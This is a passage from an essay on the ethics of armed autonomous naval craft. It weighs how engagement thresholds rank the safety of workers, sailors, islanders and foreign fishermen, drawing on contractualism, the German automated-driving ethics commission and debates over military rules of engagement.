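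The formula assumes that harms can be added up, so that ten deaths are ten times as bad as one. Some philosophers reject this. John Taurek argued in 1977 that no one person suffers the combined harm, and that numbers alone are no reason to save a larger group over a smaller one. Utilitarian ethics judges acts by the total good and harm they do. Thieme and colleagues warn that engineers may prefer it because it translates easily into cost-benefit analysis. Other theories may be equally or more relevant.

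The formula also leaves out rights. Long has the same reservation about courts, because needlessly locking someone up harms him and arguably violates a right, and it is an open question how to weigh a risk of harm against a risk of violating a right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, theories that maximise expected value may not easily accommodate absolute prohibitions or the moral importance of risks that never materialise. For example, if the craft fires at a fisherman and misses, he has a serious complaint even though he is unhurt.

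Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong could try to use the formula by making B infinite. The threshold is then 100 per cent, and the craft never fires because no sensor ever provides that much certainty. A milder view forbids firing unless the probability of hostility exceeds some fixed level, much as a court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney explains that such levels seem arbitrary because it is hard to say where the number comes from, or why it should be 95 per cent rather than 90.

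The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found another difficulty. Suppose the rule allows an action only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5 per cent, and two boats approach, each 96 per cent likely to be hostile. Taken separately, the craft may fire at each boat, because the chance of a mistake is 4 per cent. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is nearly 8 per cent, so firing at both breaks the rule if that counts as a single action. Whether the craft may defend the platform would then depend on how its programmers divided up its actions.

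*In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) considers the ethics of killing under uncertainty and concludes that a fixed standard of proof faces insurmountable obstacles. Lazar finds it more promising to fit moral duties into decision theory. If he is right, something like the formula could survive, with weights that reflect a duty not to kill the innocent as well as the number of deaths.

A defender of rights can still object to the word "ranking". On this view, a fisherman must not be shot on a guess because nobody may treat him that way, and the refusal doesn't imply that his life is worth more than a worker's. That is a fair description of the motive, but the rule still puts the workers in more danger than a lower threshold for firing would, and they may want to know that before they agree to live on the platform.

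## Whether the choice can be justified in advance

The platform's workers can at least read the rule and turn down the job. A fisherman whose engine fails nearby gets no such choice, and the people who set the craft's engagement threshold will probably never meet him. This suggests an argument against fixing such a setting in advance:

1. Anyone who designs an armed autonomous craft has to rank people's safety.
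2. The ranking binds strangers who never agreed to it.
3. Reasonable moral views rank the same people differently.
4. When designers choose the ranking, they don't know facts that would matter at the moment of decision.
5. Therefore designers have no justification that everyone affected could accept.

### Testing the premises

Designers of an armed craft can't avoid ranking people, since even a rule of never firing favours the people in an approaching boat over those whom the boat may be about to attack. But designers can make the ranking matter less often. Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to write rules for driverless cars. Its 2017 report wanted manufacturers to prevent dilemmas by every technical means, from better brakes to limits on where a car may drive. At sea, a net that fouls propellers or a shelter for workers serves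 the same purpose.

The strangers' lack of agreement to the ranking proves little by itself. People who live under a flight path never agreed to have aircraft overhead, and foreign sailors never voted for the laws of the coasts they pass. If every risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, nobody could run a ferry. A fairer test is whether the strangers could reasonably accept the ranking if somebody explained it to them.

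Reasonable views differ, as the thresholds of 29, 40 and 55 per cent in the platform example showed, but they overlap. Hardly anyone would forbid a craft to sink an explosive boat that certainly has no one aboard, or allow it to fire on a passing freighter to save itself.

More seriously, the designers don't know in advance what situation the craft will face. The commission concluded that a choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, including how people behave, and that nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. A court may find that a driver who killed one person to save several acted unlawfully, and still excuse him because of the circumstances. Designers can't turn such verdicts, which are reached with hindsight, into general instructions.

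People on the spot often lack the decisive facts too, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did. Designers also have some advantages, including months to think and perhaps records of how often unlit boats turn out to be harmless. But they can't know facts that emerge only at the time, such as whether a woman is holding up a child or a bomb.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. People who disagree about a ranking may still accept a fair way of choosing one, just as voters pay taxes they voted against. Designers could therefore answer the argument with either a principle or a procedure that everyone affected could accept.

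### One case for comparing principles

Imagine an uncrewed naval craft that guards the power cable to an island in winter, outside any country's territorial sea. A boat with five people aboard stops over the cable and doesn't answer. The software puts the chance that they are saboteurs at 20 per cent. A neutral freighter is passing behind them, and the navy has a support boat nearby with a crew of six. The island has no backup supply, so cutting the cable would kill ten islanders on average. The designers can choose one of three responses:

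- The craft fires from a distance. This kills everyone in the boat, and stray shots kill an average of 0.5 sailors on the freighter.
- The craft calls the support boat to go alongside and look. If the five are harmless, nobody gets hurt. If they are saboteurs, they kill three of the navy's sailors on average before the craft kills all five.
- The craft holds fire and reports. Nobody at sea gets hurt, but saboteurs would cut the cable.

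The expected deaths are:

| Response | Navy's crew | Freighter's crew | Harmless people in the boat | Saboteurs | Islanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Inspect | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A principle of least total harm favours inspection, but only narrowly. If saboteurs would kill all six of the support crew, the total for inspection rises to 2.2 and holding fire becomes the better choice. If saboteurs' deaths are then left out, inspection is better again, with a total of 1.2 against 2 for holding fire. The islanders' safety would therefore depend on a guess about the outcome of a fight that has never happened, and on whether the saboteurs' deaths count.

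### The navy's own sailors or strangers

Some people think it matters who the victims are, as well as how many die. In 2005, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin published a ranking for fighting terrorism. Under this ranking, a state should protect its own civilians first, then uninvolved foreigners in territory it effectively controls, then its own soldiers, then uninvolved foreigners elsewhere, and finally people involved in terrorism. In a 2004 account from JCFA, an Israeli research institute, a member of the committee that developed the principles describes foreigners under effective control as "almost like our citizens".

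If the islanders are the navy's fellow citizens, this ranking rules out holding fire, which endangers them, and inspection, which endangers the sailors. That leaves firing, which kills 4.5 innocent people on average. Kasher and Yadlin would probably refuse to fire, because they also require proportionality and convincing evidence. But then the ranking alone can't determine what the craft should do, so its designers need another rule.

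The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer attacked the ranking after the Gaza war of 2008–2009, in an exchange with Kasher and Yadlin in The New York Review of Books. Kasher and Yadlin argued that a conscript is a citizen in uniform, so the state owes him a justification for risking his life. They saw no justification for exposing him to more danger once the army had made effective efforts to warn foreign civilians, for example with leaflets and phone calls. Margalit and Walzer answered that some civilians stay because they are ill, are caring for someone or have nowhere to go. They argued that an army has to find out whether civilians have left, which usually endangers soldiers.

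Finding out who is in a boat means going alongside it, so Margalit and Walzer's view supports inspection. They accept that a state has a special duty to defend its own citizens, and that it may risk soldiers for them without doing the same for foreigners. But they hold that civilians' citizenship is irrelevant when soldiers put them at risk. On this view, the navy may guard its own island and leave other islands unguarded, but it may not shoot more readily because the people in the boat are foreign.

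*Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality*, a critique of Margalit and Walzer's view, describes it as requiring a commander to accept only as much harm to civilians as he would if they were citizens of his own state. Designers could apply this test by asking whether their navy would approve a setting if its own fishermen were in the boats. Kasher and Yadlin object that states don't accept such deaths at all when they solve problems at home, so the test would forbid nearly every attack and reward terrorists who hide among civilians.

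Each side leaves designers with a practical problem. Margalit and Walzer say that soldiers must accept "some" risk. An officer can interpret that word, but a programmer has to turn it into a number. Bohrer and Osiel describe a third position, held by the philosopher David Luban, that would at least supply a number because it values soldiers' and civilians' lives equally.

Kasher and Yadlin's ranking depends on who has effective control. A navy arguably controls its own territorial sea, so a foreign fisherman 11 miles from the coast would rank above its sailors, while one 13 miles out would rank below them. A fisherman might not know which side of the line he was on. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, the risk of death is part of a professional soldier's job but not of a conscript's. On that view, a fisherman's chance of being shot could depend on whether the navy uses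 conscripts, and he could fairly object to that.

Much of this dispute disappears if the craft itself goes alongside, with its camera and loudspeaker. If that works as well as sending the support boat, only saboteurs die, and the expected total falls to 1. Kasher and Yadlin accept losses that don't endanger soldiers, and an empty boat would be such a loss. The two sides would still disagree about how to weigh the islanders against foreigners at sea.

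### What each person could accept beforehand

In his theory of contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon tries to consider each person's point of view separately. He holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Small complaints from many people don't add up to outweigh one person's large complaint. The theory therefore fits the worry about strangers well, but contractualists disagree about how to apply it to risk.

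One version, ex ante contractualism, considers what each person can expect beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the philosopher Johann Frick's argument for it, which concerns a million children with a deadly virus. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child and the safer one 8. About a thousand children will die if the doctors choose the riskier vaccine, but the doctors can tell every family that it gave their child better prospects.

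A navy could say something similar if the people at risk from its craft also benefit from the cable. Suppose each islander has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of dying in a power cut. The craft reduces that to 1 in 10,000 but adds a 1 in 20,000 chance that it will shoot him by mistake while he is fishing. His total risk falls by 85 per cent, so he has good reason to accept the craft.

A foreign fisherman gets only the added risk. Endörfer (2025) discusses a similar case about aircraft in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. Ten million people who never fly each have a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris, so we should expect about ten injuries. Ex ante contractualists allow flying, because each person's risk is tiny compared with what a passenger would lose if flying were forbidden. Ex post contractualists consider the expected victims instead.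 They have to forbid flying, because somebody will almost certainly suffer a severe injury, which is worse than missing a flight. Critics reply that the same reasoning would forbid many ordinary activities.

With the cable, the ex ante version favours the craft, because an islander's risk falls by 17 times as much as the foreign fisherman's rises. The ex post version comes closer to a tie, since somebody dies either way and contractualists don't add up deaths. The fisherman can also say that falling debris is a poor comparison, because the craft aims at him. Endörfer notes that contractualists can count objections to a kind of conduct apart from its consequences, and deliberately shooting someone on a guess seems a good candidate for such an objection.

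Endörfer's own objection is that the ex ante version treats victims callously. If the principle counts only a person's risk beforehand, it can require only compensation reduced in proportion to that risk. If full compensation for the fisherman's death would be a million pounds, a 1-in-20,000 risk of it would require only £50, which his widow is unlikely to consider adequate. Endörfer prefers something like a principle from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, under which people may impose a risk only if they guarantee the eventual victims enough compensation to reasonably reduce the harm. Such a guarantee would help the widow, though it could do little for the fisherman himself.

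Rüger objects to how ex ante contractualism treats ignorance. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, in which case the glass disfigures the hostages and lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists say you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualists then have to let the person in the ordinary box die, and Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that difference.

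This matters for a designer, who may find it convenient not to know which boats the software misjudges. If nobody tests for this, everyone's risk looks equal. Tests might show that the danger falls mostly on people in wooden canoes, who would then have a much stronger complaint. Frick allows people to act without costly information if the limit on what they spend to get it is justifiable. A navy that can afford the craft can surely afford to test whether it misjudges canoes. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. It would let the fisherman object to his risk and his widow to his death, though it leaves open how much each objection should weigh.

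### Applying the rules for driverless cars

The German commission's ninth rule is that those involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who aren't. It also bans "offsetting" victims against one another, so a car may not kill one person to save several. The rules aren't binding, according to Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published*, but the law firm also reported that the German government adopted a plan in August 2017 to implement them.

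In the cable case, the navy creates the risk by sending an armed craft, so the rule protects the freighter's crew and any harmless people in the boat. That rules out firing, but it doesn't settle whether to inspect or hold fire, because the islanders are uninvolved too. Another of the commission's rules puts human life before property, which suggests letting the saboteurs damage the cable, but ten people on the island would then die. The commission knew the rule could fail in this way, and gave the example of property damage that brings down a city's power grid. It adopted the rule anyway, because engineers can build it into a car and it should reduce harm in most cases.

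The commission does allow general programming that reduces the number of victims, if it reduces every road user's risk equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which benefits everyone before anyone knows who will suffer a rare side effect. The foreign fisherman is again the exception, because the craft only adds to his risk. The commission's members couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them, and they asked for further research.

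The rules concern accidents, in which a driver seldom has to consider whether a pedestrian intends to attack the passengers. They therefore give good guidance about the freighter but little about saboteurs. Most people think a guard may use force to stop saboteurs if necessary.

### Rules of engagement already rank people

Defenders of autonomous craft can reply that navies have always ranked people's safety in advance. Rules of engagement set out when crews may use force and against whom. If a crew may fire at a silent boat only once it is within 100 metres, the rule puts the safety of harmless boaters above the crew's. A distance of 500 metres does the opposite. The admiral who chooses the distance doesn't know who will be in the boat, and the boaters never agreed to his choice. If he can justify it, it is hard to see why a designer can't justify writing the same distance into software.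 If he can't, navies would have to abandon rules of engagement and leave each frightened gunner to decide, which would be worse.

In *Determining Norms for Warfare in New Situations*, Kasher and Yadlin describe ethical doctrine as a link between an army's abstract values and the rules and orders for particular missions. Settling ethical questions in advance lets people debate them calmly.

One answer is that a person can depart from an order. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He was right, whereas software that simply passed on the alarm would have reported an attack. But people also depart from orders to kill people the orders protect. The freedom to disobey is valuable only if people use it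 more often for mercy than for revenge, and nobody has good figures on that.

Another answer is that one design repeats the same choice across a fleet. Suppose a navy has 100 patrol boats, and each human crew has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly treating people who stand up in a boat as a threat. If the crews' errors are independent, one crew on average will make this mistake, and the chance that five or more will is about 0.3 per cent. If all 100 boats instead run the same software, and that software has a 1 per cent chance of containing the mistake, the average is still one boat, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 make the mistake and a 99 per cent chance that none does.

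Using the same software on every craft therefore makes a widespread mistake much more likely, though it doesn't make mistakes more common on average. Fishermen who stand up to wave for help, for example, might be in danger wherever the navy patrols. But once somebody finds the error, engineers can correct a whole fleet's software more quickly than a navy can retrain 100 crews. The difference between software and human crews is also smaller in practice, because crews from one navy share their training and some of its mistakes.

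Rules of engagement typically let a crew fire on a boat that shows "hostile intent", and the officer decides whether a particular boat shows it. The designers of an autonomous craft have to replace that judgement with training images and a numerical threshold. This difference matters when the target is a boat with people in it, but it hardly matters when the rule is to shoot down any missile heading for the ship, because that rule leaves an officer little to judge.

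The appeal to rules of engagement therefore works only for narrow tasks. Even there, it shows only that software is no worse than current practice. Navies keep many of their rules of engagement secret, and foreign fishermen have never had much chance to say whether they find them acceptable.

### Whether dilemmas teach designers anything

Some philosophers think cases like the island's cable are a distraction. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses trolley problems, such as whether to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. He says philosophers use these problems to study moral intuitions, and that the problems artificially give the person choosing perfect knowledge and only a few options. He doubts that a real car will ever face one, and thinks they offer nothing new to ethical theory or to programmers.

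Müller is right that designers shouldn't spend their time listing dilemmas. A real craft would not know that ten islanders will die, and it would have more options than firing, inspecting or holding fire. But the ranking doesn't depend on a rare dilemma. A threshold applies to every uncertain contact, and over thousands of contacts it distributes risk between groups even if no single encounter resembles a trolley problem. Müller himself suggests that the real issue with autonomous weapons may be how they distribute risk. An attacker at sea who knows a craft's rules can also create a dilemma on purpose, for example by taking passengers along, a complication that mostly doesn't arise on the roads.

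### Who may choose the ranking

If no principle satisfies everyone, it matters more who chooses. Christoph Lütge, a member of the German commission, told the Technical University of Munich that "programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Engineers know best what a sensor can distinguish, but this doesn't give them the authority to decide whether a fisherman lives. They may have to choose anyway if nobody else does, because the software won't run without a setting.

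A navy has legal responsibility for its weapons and knows what its sailors face, but for the same reason it has an interest in putting its sailors first. It may also be reluctant to explain itself. *The Most Moral Army in the World*, a critique of the Israeli code on fighting terrorism, says that the code's full text doesn't seem to have appeared anywhere. The people who wrote the code explained its principles in academic articles instead.

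A parliament can debate the ranking in public, and voters can remove its members. It represents the islanders well but does not represent the foreign fisherman. A parliament may also have no right to make some choices, even for its own citizens. After the attacks of September 2001, Germany passed a law that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to kill people with it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck this power down, holding that it violated the right to life and human dignity insofar as it affected innocent people on board.

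The court struck down the law even though it required a minister to make the decision at the time. The court was also troubled that those giving the order would often be unsure what was happening on the aircraft. It didn't object to the law's use against an aircraft carrying only attackers. By analogy, a German law could let a guard craft sink a boat carrying only saboteurs, but not one with a hostage at the wheel. The judgment shows that a democratic vote isn't always enough to justify such a choice in advance, though it doesn't bind other countries or settle what a navy may do in war.

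The state where the fisherman's boat is registered could negotiate rules for armed guard craft on his behalf, just as states already make agreements that let foreign coast guards board their ships. But many merchant ships fly the flag of a country that none of the crew comes from, and a small fishing boat may not be registered anywhere.

An international body could represent more of the people at risk. Seafarers' unions can already speak at the International Maritime Organization, but only governments vote. The International Labour Organization offers a better model, because workers' and employers' delegates vote alongside governments. It adopted its main convention on seafarers' working conditions this way in 2006. That convention excludes fishing crews, who have a separate one, so a body based on this model would have to include them deliberately. The larger obstacle is that navies are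 unlikely to let foreign delegates set their thresholds, and the recent talks in Geneva produced no binding rule.

Dividing the task seems more realistic. States could agree on a few limits that most moral views support, such as a ban on setting a lower threshold for foreigners. Each parliament could then choose a ranking within those limits, and the navy and its engineers would apply it. The fisherman would still have no vote in that parliament, but the limits would partly protect him from its preference for its own voters.

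### What procedures can add

Publishing the ranking would let people object to it before anyone dies. The German commission wanted guidance on programming driverless cars to be public and reviewed by an independent body. Navies will answer that attackers would exploit a published threshold. That is a good reason to hide what raises a boat's score, but a weaker reason to hide the threshold, because an attacker who knows that a craft fires at 90 per cent still can't see his own score. An owner could also publish how it weighs innocent people against workers, and how often the software wrongly flags each kind of boat.

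Outside reviewers could check those figures. Participants in the 2022 workshop described by Thieme and colleagues discussed requiring autonomous systems to be at least as safe as those people operate, but noted that there isn't enough historical data to compare them. Summarizing earlier workshops, Thieme and colleagues add that technical specialists are optimistic by nature, which makes it harder to check a machine's performance. Reviewers therefore need test data that the builder didn't choose. They also need the power to keep a craft in port, because if they can only comment, they will make the owner look responsible without changing the ranking.

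Limits on area and duration answer the argument more directly, because they reduce what designers don't know. An owner who sends a craft to one cable for two days can check the weather forecast, the fishing season and which ships are due. The craft will also meet fewer strangers. But these limits don't guarantee that the craft will behave well within them. Thieme and colleagues describe more than half a dozen driverless taxis that stopped in a San Francisco street in June 2022 and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, although they were inside the area where they were supposed to work.

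Involving the people at risk early could change which options are considered as well as how they are ranked. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran the *VerSich* project from 2021 to 2022 to bring ethical, legal and social questions into the design of autonomous security systems from the start. Its institute for protecting maritime infrastructure says in *Social aspects of safety and security research* that it examines the needs of interest groups and makes results available to those affected. This is better than asking nobody, but people who only receive results cannot change them. Some of those most at risk, such as migrants and crews from distant countries, are also hard to consult.

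Fishermen who work near the cable are easier to find. They could tell the designers which boats carry no radio, where engines tend to fail, and which signals people would understand at night. The owner might then hand out cheap transponders or move the patrol away from a fishing ground. It could also promise to compensate the families of anyone the craft shoots by mistake, without making them prove fault. If the fishermen still reject the threshold, the owner should have to answer their objections before it arms the craft.
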